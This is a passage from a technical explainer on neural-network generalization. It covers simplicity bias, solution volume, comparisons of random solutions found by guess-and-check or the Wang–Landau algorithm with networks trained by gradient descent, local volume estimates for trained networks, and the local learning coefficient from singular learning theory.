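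The spread of the weights also determines where training starts, so training rather than volume could explain these differences. Mingard and colleagues therefore estimated what volume alone predicts for the seven-input network. They multiplied the volume at each level of complexity by the average chance that the best functions at that level fit the training set, much as in the annealed calculation. This estimate reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the functions the trained networks computed.

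### Activation functions and preferred complexity

Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions that many architectures compute when their weights are random. It used three measures, which were how compressible each function is, the frequencies of the waves that add up to it, and the orders of the polynomials that add up to it. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. One reason is that multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by ten only multiplies its output by ten, while doing the same to a tanh unit turns its smooth curve into something close to a step.

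Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, favour simpler functions, and multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, favours more complex ones. The number of units per layer had no effect on complexity. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 produced fairly repetitive text, which became more complex when tanh or sine replaced the usual activation function.

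Teney and colleagues also trained networks on a task where a preference for simplicity is a poor fit. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more rapidly the label alternates as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalized in all three after the researchers tuned the size of the signals entering those functions. Others failed however they were tuned, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough for generalization.

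### Why the number of examples grows with log(1/p)

If a random network has probability p of computing the target function, about log(1/p) examples are enough to learn it, up to a factor that depends on the required accuracy. The argument uses guess and check, which draws weights at random until a network fits all the training examples. Guess and check is one way to carry out the Gibbs learner's draw.

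The draws do not depend on the data, so the networks could be listed in advance. The target function appears after about 1/p draws on average. Because it fits any training set, the search never goes past it. The learner therefore chooses from only about 1/p networks, even if weight space contains far more functions.

By the union bound, the chance that any network on the list with a test error of at least ε fits m independent examples is at most about (1 − ε)^m/p, which is no more than e^(−εm)/p. This is small once m is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/ε. Allowing for the random length of the list, Buzaglo and colleagues prove that

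m = [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε

examples are enough for the chosen network to have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as p is below ½ and δ below 0.2.

Suppose p is 10⁻³⁰, and we want an error below 10% with 95% probability. Then ln(1/p) is 69, and the formula gives about 800 examples. If the target is 10³⁰ times rarer, so that p is 10⁻⁶⁰, the formula gives about 1,500 examples, which is less than twice as many.

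The same logarithm, ln(1/p), bounds the expected total number of mistakes made by a Gibbs learner that draws new weights before each example, because the target always fits and the solution volume therefore never falls below p. When p is 10⁻³⁰, the bound is about 69 mistakes.

For real tasks p is unknown, but a similar bound uses the solution volume of the training set instead. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this volume by treating the network as infinitely wide, so that its outputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. For 10,000 MNIST images, divided into the digits 0–4 and 5–9, the bound on a convolutional network's error was 13.4%, and the trained network's error was 2.3%. A bound of 13.4% corresponds to a solution volume of about 10⁻⁶²⁰. The average over all possible labelings of 10,000 images is far smaller, at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. For CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, hardly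 better than guessing, and the actual error was 32%. The bound applies to random draws, which gradient training may or may not resemble.

### Wide students and narrow teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues calculated a lower bound on p for the case where a narrow "teacher" network supplies the labels. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The "student" network has as many layers as the teacher but more hidden units. It computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the remaining units can then take any value.

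Suppose the teacher and student each have 100 inputs and one hidden layer, with 5 hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, and each weight has 16 possible values. The student has 101,000 weights. It copies the teacher if the 500 incoming weights of five units and the outgoing weights of all 1,000 units have the right values. That is 1,500 weights, so p is at least 16⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. The table shows how many examples guarantee an error below 10%, with 95% probability, depending on which weights the bound counts.

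| Weights counted | Number of weights | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 505 | 14,000 |
| Those the student must match | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| All of the student's | 101,000 | 2,800,000 |

The guarantee for the student therefore needs fewer than half as many examples as the student has weights. It also implies that bad solutions are rare in the version space of almost any data set. With 60,000 examples, solutions with an error of 10% or more typically fill less than about 10⁻¹³² of that space.

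The guarantee still requires more examples for a wider student, about 290,000 if it has 10,000 hidden units. Deeper networks also need more examples, because the weights to each copied unit from every silenced unit in the layer below must be zero. With ten teacher units and 1,000 student units in every layer, about 10,000 weights per layer must have particular values. If each unit has an extra weight that multiplies its input and can switch it off, only about 2,100 must.

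Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar theorem for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, if the training examples are at least a minimum distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units change sign. For Gaussian inputs, they found that this distance is close to the limits of numerical precision, so the guarantee is no better than the one for discrete weights.

Nobody knows how narrow a teacher can be for a realistic task. ResNet50, an image classifier, has an error of about 25% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The bound would guarantee that error only if there were a perfect teacher with 5% as many channels in each layer as ResNet50, or about 159,000 parameters in total. Buzaglo and colleagues could not check whether such a network exists.

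### Whether the explanation is circular

All these results depend on the target as well as the network. Suppose a typical solution is right on 90% of the inputs left out of training, and the correct answers on those inputs alone are then reversed. The training set, the version space and every volume in it stay the same, but the typical solution is now wrong on 90% of those inputs. For this reason, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object to the claim that networks generalize because good solutions have a large volume. They write that volume, as a basic explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined". They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which can be defined without a target.

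Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with a coloured band beside them, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks whose random weights favoured simple functions relied mainly on the colour, so they did well on test images where the label followed the colour and badly where it followed the digit. Networks whose random weights favoured functions of intermediate complexity did best when the label followed the digit.

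The objection shows that volume alone cannot explain generalization. Simplicity bias alone can't either, because it helps only when the target is simple. Both explanations need an assumption about the task, which in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues is that a narrow teacher exists.

With that assumption stated, the explanation is no longer a tautology, because researchers can measure P(f) before they choose a task, and a prediction based on it can fail. For example, ReLU networks are biased toward simple functions, which correctly predicts that they have trouble with rapidly alternating labels. The MNIST estimate also measures how well a prior suits a task, because the true labels have about 10²³⁹⁰ times the volume of an average labeling.

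Researchers have not yet explained why real tasks suit the networks that people use. Part of the answer may be selection, since Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers kept components such as ReLU because they worked well on real data. Calling the tasks simple doesn't explain the fit, because simplicity depends on how one chooses to describe them. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study of an idealized method of prediction that favours short programs, argues that any predictor that can be run must use a computable measure of description length. Even if Kolmogorov complexity were an objective standard, a real network's simplicity bias would be relative to such a measure.

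## Tests of whether gradient training follows volume

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, but in practice people train networks. Several groups have compared trained networks with randomly drawn networks that fit the same training data. If training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, the two kinds should generalize equally well and compute the same functions equally often. The results conflict, with random networks doing about as well as trained ones in some experiments, much worse in others, and better in some experiments on small networks.

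### How often training finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the comparison function by function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell odd digits from even ones in 10,000 MNIST images, and did this a million times from different random weights. Each run stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded the network's labels for 100 test images and counted networks that gave the same 100 labels as computing the same function. This leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training data.

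They also needed each function's share of the version space. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so they used the Gaussian approximation for infinitely wide networks. With the outputs on the training images fixed, it gives the distribution of outputs on the test images, and they drew from this distribution a million times. These draws differ somewhat from those of the Gibbs learner, which accepts any network whose outputs have the right signs. The calculation favours networks whose outputs are close to the training targets of +1 or −1, and it describes an infinitely wide network instead of one with 1,024 units per layer.

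The average test error was 1.61% for the random draws and 1.88% for the trained networks. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample. For the most common functions, the probability of reaching a function by training and the probability of drawing it at random usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the data has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other versions of gradient descent, for pictures of clothing and for film reviews.

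Many of these further experiments used cross-entropy, a more common training loss that keeps falling as the output for the correct class grows. This loss required another approximation, expectation propagation, which replaces an intractable distribution with a Gaussian one. The researchers applied it only to functions that training had found, so these experiments could not reveal any large-volume function that training misses.

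The agreement is also less surprising than it seems given the number of possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of a function's probability. Each distribution can then be described by about a hundred error rates, most of them close to zero because trained and random networks both classify most images correctly. The agreement means that both kinds of network tend to misclassify the same few images, which might also be true of other good classifiers.

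Randomizing 20% of the training labels made the task harder and weakened the match. The average test error was 5.8% for the random draws and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the random draws, so training still found nearly all the functions with a large volume. But these functions made up only 24.3% of the training runs. The other runs ended at functions that did not appear among the random draws.

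The settings of the training algorithm also mattered. With Adam and cross-entropy, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images more than doubled the test error, from 1.13% to 2.67%, although batch size has no effect on volume. Mingard and colleagues conclude that volume is the main influence on what training finds and that such settings have a secondary effect.

### Guess and check with few examples

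Guess and check needs no approximation, because every network it accepts is a random solution. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* to argue for what they called the volume hypothesis. The hypothesis is that networks generalize mainly because good solutions fill most of the low-loss volume, and that the optimizer's bias is secondary. In their experiments with few training examples, guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, as did Pattern Search, another method that uses no gradients.

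Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the initial weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces very large outputs. Once a network with such outputs classifies every example correctly, its cross-entropy loss and gradients are close to zero. Training then practically stops, even if some examples are very close to the boundary between the classes.

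Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With starting weights scaled to the size of each layer, which is standard practice, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network changes the size of the outputs but not the classification.

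The same property makes it hard to compare networks by their loss, since scaling up the weights of a network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing its answers. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the outputs by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output that they found on any image, which better reflects how far an image is from the boundary. At a fixed corrected loss, random solutions improve with width under Chiang and colleagues' correction but get worse under Peleg and Hein's, so Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on test accuracy alone.

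Wider networks had higher test accuracy when trained with SGD. Random solutions were about equally accurate at every width, and the chance that a random network fits the data also stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made random solutions less accurate on test data, and trained networks either got worse or stayed the same. When the researchers started SGD from a network found by guess and check, training nearly always improved its test accuracy, even though the network already fitted all the training examples.

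Much of the accuracy still comes from the architecture. Guessing would be right half the time on this task. Trained networks beat guessing by 46 percentage points, and the random solutions beat it by about 33.

The largest training set in these experiments had 32 images. If a random network has an even chance of classifying each image correctly, it fits all 32 about once in four billion draws. With 600 images and ten classes, the chance would be around 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so studying larger training sets requires a method that doesn't rely on drawing networks at random until one fits.

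### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Physicists Wang and Landau published such a method in 2001. For a network in which each weight is +1 or −1, the method can estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Counting these settings directly would take too long even for small networks. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, calculate that checking every setting of a perceptron with 100 such weights would take more than 10¹³ years at one setting per nanosecond.

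A walk through weight space that flips a few weights at a time spends nearly all its time among the most common kinds of settings. To spend equal time at every combination of accuracies, it would have to visit each setting with a probability proportional to 1/g. Since g is unknown at the start, the algorithm estimates it during the walk:

1. Set g to 1 for every combination of accuracies, and set a factor f to e, about 2.72.
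2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, go back to the old weights.
4. Multiply g at the current combination by f, and add one to the number of visits to that combination.
5. From time to time, check whether the histogram of visits is flat, for example whether the smallest count is above 80% of the average. If it is, set all the counts to zero, replace f with √f and continue from step 2.

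Each visit raises the estimate of g, which makes the walk less likely to return and drives it towards combinations it has rarely visited. The estimate is crude at first, when f is large. Once the corrections become small, a flat histogram indicates that g is close to proportional to the true count. The algorithm stops when f is very close to 1.

The five-weight perceptron shows why the acceptance rule works. Its four levels of accuracy contain 1, 15, 15 and 1 settings, and the teacher is the only setting at the highest level. A walk that accepts every flip spends 1/32 of its time at the teacher. With the correct g, the walk accepts every proposed move to the teacher but only one in 15 proposed moves away from it, so it spends a quarter of its time there.

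Mele and colleagues used the algorithm to count the settings at each number of training errors. Testing the volume hypothesis also requires recording test accuracy and finding the accuracy at which g is largest among the settings that fit all the training data. If g has a sharp peak, nearly all solutions have a test accuracy close to the peak, and so does a network that the Gibbs learner draws.

### Small networks in which random solutions do better

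*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied the algorithm to a small, fully connected network and a data set of points arranged in spirals, and found that differences in volume favour solutions that generalize.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to larger networks and other tasks. Their weights were continuous, so they confined each to a fixed range to keep the total volume finite. For the larger networks they used molecular dynamics, which moves all the weights at once, treating them as atoms and the loss as their energy. They then compared typical networks with trained networks that had the same training loss.

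In one experiment, a convolutional network with 362 weights learned to recognize digits from 250 MNIST images. At a training loss of about 0.04, a typical network classified 76% of test images correctly, compared with 68% for networks trained with SGD. As a check, Yang and colleagues ran a long simulation at a low temperature, without the Wang–Landau corrections, and test accuracy slowly rose towards 76%. It also rose when they counted only moments with a training loss between 0.040 and 0.041, so the improvement did not come just from fitting the training data better.

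Typical networks also predicted house prices and classified a small set of CIFAR-10 photographs better than networks trained with SGD. They did slightly better or about equally well at predicting a property of polymers with a language model. For that task, the researchers varied only 38,501 weights in the language model's last layers.

The advantage shrank as networks became wider. On a spiral task with 250 training points, it disappeared in a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each (about a million weights). That comparison was with Adam because SGD did poorly. Experiments on house prices, digits and polymers showed a similar trend.

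*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers a possible explanation for the poor performance of gradient training, comparing it to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes trapped in a glassy state. The paper also reports that typical networks have an even larger advantage in systems that show grokking, a sudden improvement in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

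The way Yang and colleagues selected typical networks may also have helped those networks. When the weights are bounded, a very low loss requires outputs that are right by a clear margin, while guess and check accepts networks that are barely right on some examples.

### From 30 to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of training data explains the conflict between these results. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to study convolutional networks with ±1 weights on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one 76,282 and a wider one 151,862. Each training set had 30, 300 or 600 images, split equally among the ten classes.

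The researchers compared the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors with the average accuracy of trained networks. The training method, BinaryConnect, adjusts continuous values but uses only their signs as weights. They trained some networks on the full training set at every step (GD) and others on small batches (SGD), using Adam for both. Each cell of the table gives the results for 30, 300 and 600 examples, in that order.

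| Data and network | Accuracy of a random solution (%) | Lead of GD (points) | Lead of SGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 66.6 / 75.0 | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 70.5 / 72.9 | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 68.7 / 77.1 | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 62.1 / 67.3 | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
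| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 61.5 / 65.6 | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 62.0 / 68.1 | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

For the base network on MNIST, gradient descent reached 58.7% accuracy with 30 examples and 88.5% with 600, compared with 28.5% and 75.0% for random solutions. All twelve leads over random solutions shrank between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, eight shrank and four grew. The four that grew were both leads for the deeper network on MNIST and the SGD leads for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. These increases are smaller than the variation between training runs, so they may be due to chance.

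With more data, the test accuracies of random solutions also clustered more tightly in every case, so the accuracy of a single random draw became easier to predict. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

The leads shrink partly because every method improves with more data. With 30 MNIST examples, a random solution of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. In all six cases, random solutions with 600 examples were less accurate than solutions trained by gradient descent with 300.

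The ±1 weights may explain part of the difference, because algorithms for the ±1 perceptron also find solutions that generalize better than typical ones. Pakman and colleagues did not test whether their trained networks lie in similar dense clusters, but they caution that networks with continuous weights may behave differently.

The amount of data does not fully explain the conflict either, and the load explains it no better. Yang and colleagues used only 250 MNIST images when they found their eight-point advantage for typical networks, and Pakman and colleagues used 300 when they found a clear advantage for training.

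| Experiment on MNIST | Examples | Weights | Examples per weight | Random minus trained accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakman and colleagues, base network, GD | 30 | 75,958 | 0.0004 | −30.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 250 | 362 | 0.69 | +8 |
| Pakman and colleagues, base network, GD | 600 | 75,958 | 0.008 | −13.5 |
| Mingard and colleagues | 10,000 | about 1.9 million | 0.005 | +0.3 |

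The experiments also differ in the type of weights, the number of classes, the training method and the rule for accepting a solution. Finding out which of these matters would require changing one at a time.

### Width and depth in matrix factorization

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves results for matrix factorization, a simpler problem in which the learner has to recover a table of numbers from partial information about it. The learner represents the table as a product of several weight matrices, each corresponding to a layer of a network. Guess and check ends up generalizing no better than chance as the layers become wider, but almost perfectly as the number of layers grows. The paper also proves that gradient descent generalizes in a case with wide layers, so guess and check can be provably worse than gradient descent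 when the layers are wide.

A table with two rows and two columns illustrates both results. Suppose every entry is 1 and the network is trained on all but the bottom right one. If the network has two layers and a single hidden unit, it computes each entry as the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The rows are then multiples of each other, so fitting the three training entries forces the fourth to be 1.

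With k hidden units, each entry is a sum of k such products. If the weights are random and k is large, the four entries become nearly independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting three of them then gives no information about the fourth, so in a random solution the fourth entry is distributed as it would be without any data.

Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is a table whose rows are nearly multiples of each other. For two-by-two matrices with Gaussian entries, the part of the table that departs from this pattern typically halves, relative to the rest, with each added matrix, so after ten matrices it is about a thousandth of the rest. The three visible entries then nearly determine the fourth again, if one scales the matrices so that their product neither explodes nor vanishes.

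The result for large width does not hold for every wide network. Mingard and colleagues' calculation for infinitely wide networks gave an error of only 1.61% on MNIST. In an infinitely wide ReLU network, the outputs for two similar images are strongly correlated, so the label of one helps predict the label of the other. The entries of the two-by-two table are not similar in this way. Whether width harms random solutions therefore depends on how the training and test inputs are related.

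Experiments on classification have also given conflicting results about width and depth. Peleg and Hein found that greater width made little difference to random solutions and that greater depth made them worse. Pakman and colleagues found that the wider network's random solutions were slightly better than the base network's in five of six comparisons, and that depth had mixed effects.

### Extrapolating to large models

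The largest network in the Wang–Landau experiments had about a million weights and learned a function of two variables, while large language models have many billions of weights. Even with 600 images, Pakman and colleagues needed 13 to 27 days per network on four or six graphics processors. Each step of the walk tests the network on all the training and test images, and larger networks and datasets need more steps. On MNIST, doubling the number of weights roughly doubled the running time.

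Extrapolation therefore has to rely on conflicting trends. More data brought random solutions closer to trained ones, but greater width shifted the comparison in favour of training in the experiments of Peleg and Hein and of Yang and colleagues. Developers of large models usually increase network size and data together, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

This comparison is possible over only one doubling, from the base network with 300 examples to the wider network with 600, which has the same load. Gradient descent's lead fell from 16.6 to 11.9 points on MNIST and from 14.4 to 11.5 on Fashion-MNIST. SGD's lead fell from 11.7 to 10.2 points on MNIST but rose from 7.3 to 11.7 on Fashion-MNIST. This is too little evidence to predict what happens when the network and the training set both grow by factors of thousands or millions.

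The gap may close slowly even if adding data alone continues to narrow it. For the base network on MNIST, gradient descent's lead fell by about 17% with each doubling of the data. At that rate, it would still lead by about four points with the full training set of 60,000 images. Three training set sizes are too few to establish such a rate, which could also differ for continuous weights.

Equal test accuracy would also be weaker evidence than equal probabilities for each function, because two methods can make the same number of errors on different inputs. Mingard and colleagues compared the functions, but they identified each one by its labels on at most 100 test inputs of the same kind as the training data. Two networks that agree on those inputs count as the same function even if they behave differently on other inputs. To predict behaviour on other kinds of input from their result, one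 has to assume that, among networks counted as the same function, training also finds each behaviour with probability proportional to its volume.

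## Measuring the volume around one trained network

Pakman and colleagues estimated the global density of states for networks with ±1 weights, but doing so is impractical for large networks. Local volume takes less computation to estimate. It is the prior measure of the region around one trained network in which behaviour or loss stays nearly the same. Like the local entropy of a ±1 perceptron, it describes the surroundings of a single solution. Researchers have estimated it for language models, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

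### Distances in random directions

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network, which they call the anchor. They estimate the probability that a random draw from the prior lands in the region around it where networks behave almost identically to the anchor.

The method compares the networks' behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input, this averages the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor's probability for an output to the altered network's, weighting each output by the anchor's probability. At the usual threshold of 0.01 nats, the altered network's probabilities are typically about 1% lower on the outputs the anchor predicts. Unlike the training loss, the KL divergence is always zero at the anchor, so the method also works for a network that has not reached a minimum of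 the loss.

The basic estimate for a network with N weights takes four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Move the weights in a straight line in that direction, and find the distance r at which the average KL divergence reaches the threshold.
3. Repeat this for many directions, and average r^N.
4. Multiply the average by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

This gives the volume under a uniform measure, which can be infinite. For example, if one input pixel is always blank, the weights attached to it can change by any amount without affecting the outputs. Scherlis and Belrose therefore mostly measure volume under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights. They replace r^N with an integral of the Gaussian density along the line, which stays finite even if r is infinite.

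The region includes only points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without crossing the threshold. It leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space, such as those with rearranged hidden units.

### Why the simple estimate is too small

An ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, because the geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1. But at 45 degrees to the axes, the distance from the ellipse's center to its edge is only 0.14. The square of this distance is the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes, 2/(1/100 + 1/0.01) ≈ 0.02, which depends almost entirely on the short axis. Making the long axis 100 times longer would multiply the area by 100 but barely change this distance.

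For a two-dimensional ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.1, sampling enough random directions gives the right area. Half of the area lies in the 0.6% of directions closest to the long axis, and a sample of several thousand directions includes some of these. In a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with 500 semi-axes of 10 and 500 of 0.1, nearly every random direction is an almost even mixture of long and short axes, so the distance to the edge is about 0.14 each time. The estimated volume is then around 0.14^1000, or 10⁻⁸⁵⁰, times that of a ball of radius 1, while the true volume is equal to the ball's.

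The estimate would be correct on average over all possible directions, but the directions that contribute most of the volume are too rare to appear in any practical sample, so the estimate is usually too low. Large overestimates are very unlikely, because an estimate that is never negative and is right on average has a probability of at most 10^(−m) of exceeding the true value by a factor of 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat their results as lower bounds and consider the larger of two estimates for the same region more accurate.

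Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by choosing flatter directions more often, which they call preconditioning. In the two-dimensional example, they would multiply the first component of each random direction by 10 and the second by 0.1, then correct for the uneven sampling. This turns the ellipse into a circle, so every direction gives the exact area. The ideal stretching is unknown for a real network, so they approximate it using the average squared gradients that Adam records for each weight during training. In a network with 4,810 weights, this worked much better than no preconditioning. To their surprise, using the full matrix of curvatures hardly helped.

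The remaining error may not cancel when comparing two networks. Suppose a second region in 1,000 dimensions is a ball of radius 0.5. Its true volume is about 10³⁰¹ times smaller than the ellipsoid's, but under the simple estimate it appears about 10⁵⁴⁹ times larger than the ellipsoid's.

### A language model and a poisoned classifier

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of about 10^(−3.6×10⁸), or nearly 12 orders of magnitude per weight. The region may be very narrow, but the prior could also explain part of the result. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives little probability to large weights, so a region can have a small volume under it just because training has made the weights grow.

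The behavioural test used 20 passages with about 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A network that matches Pythia on those passages counts as similar even if it behaves differently on other text.

The estimated volume shrank during training, quickly at first and then more smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose had expected this, because a smaller volume means the network takes more information to specify.

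They also tested whether networks that generalize badly have less volume. W. Ronny Huang, Zeyad Emam and colleagues had introduced such a test in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020). They trained "poisoned" networks to fit the ordinary training data while doing badly on a second set of examples. These networks had much smaller volumes than normal ones, both for points arranged in spirals and for photographs of house numbers.

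Scherlis and Belrose repeated the test with a classifier of 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the normal one. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time its errors on the validation images and on the poison set began to diverge. They suggest that poisoning at first slowed learning, which kept the volume large, and later led to overfitting. At the end of training, the poisoned network also had the smaller estimated volume when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, which both networks classified well.

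This fits the volume hypothesis, since ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. But it compares the volumes around individual networks, and there could be many more poisoned solutions than normal ones. Scherlis and Belrose also say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

Exact volumes alone would not predict where training ends. Scherlis and Belrose write the probability that training ends in a region as the region's prior measure multiplied by the average factor by which training raises the probability density there. If region A has a million times the volume of region B, but training raises the density in B by a factor 100 million times as large, training ends in B 100 times as often. Their version of the volume hypothesis is that, for regions with low training loss, differences in volume matter more than differences in the density factor, but their experiments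 measured only the volume.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how volume changes as the threshold becomes stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss is at most c above its value at the minimum. As c goes to zero,

V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient. Halving a small allowed excess loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the region.

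If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each weight can vary by an amount proportional to √c, so λ is N/2. A direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing to λ, and one in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼. For example, the loss (x₁x₂ − 1)² depends on two weights, but its low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ is ½. Networks with many redundant weights can therefore have a λ far below N/2.

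The coefficient also determines which solutions a Bayesian learner favours. Suppose the learner draws weights with probability proportional to the prior measure times e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. Near a minimum, this factor strongly suppresses weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The region that remains has a volume of about n^(−λ), and its total probability is about e^(−nL) n^(−λ). The free energy is minus the logarithm of this probability:

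F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lower free energy is more probable. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but a λ 10 higher. The accurate solution is more probable when 0.001n is greater than 10 ln n, which happens above roughly 117,000 examples.

| Examples (n) | Gain from lower loss | Cost of higher λ | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | simple, by a factor of about 10³⁶ |
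| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | simple, by about 4 million |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | about equal |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122 | accurate, by about 10³⁴ |

The formula leaves out a constant for each region, which matters less as n grows. In this example, if the accurate solution's constant were larger by 20, the crossing point would move to about 138,000 examples. In a large network, the constants may be much bigger. Doubling the curvature in each of a million directions leaves λ unchanged but adds about 347,000 to the free energy. So the solution with the lower λ may not have more volume at a realistic number of examples.

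The free energy describes a learner that samples weights in proportion to their probability, and gradient descent may behave differently. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments on small networks, the loss has fallen as λ rose, both when Bayesian learners were given more data and when SGD took more steps. The theory explains this only for Bayesian learners.

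### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues sample weights near the trained network and measure how much the loss increases on average. The draws come from a distribution that favours low loss and includes a pull towards the trained weights. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss of the trained network)

where β = 1/ln n. With a million examples, an average increase of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. In a quadratic valley, each direction adds an average of 1/(2nβ) to the loss and so contributes ½ to the estimate, as it should.

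The usual sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps computed from small batches. It is fast enough for large models. Urdshals and colleagues needed about three and a half hours on one graphics processor for a language model with 6.9 billion weights.

Checking an estimate of λ requires a model whose λ is known. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for models with two weights. The main large-scale test uses deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without activation functions. Mathematicians have derived exact values of λ for these networks, and Lau and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights.

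The accuracy of sampling estimates of λ depends on the step size. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five sampling methods on deep linear networks. Every method gave accurate average estimates at some step size, but a significant fraction of SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where SGLD was accurate. Versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly by λ. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume conditions that fail even for deep linear networks, and nobody has explained why it works as well as it does.

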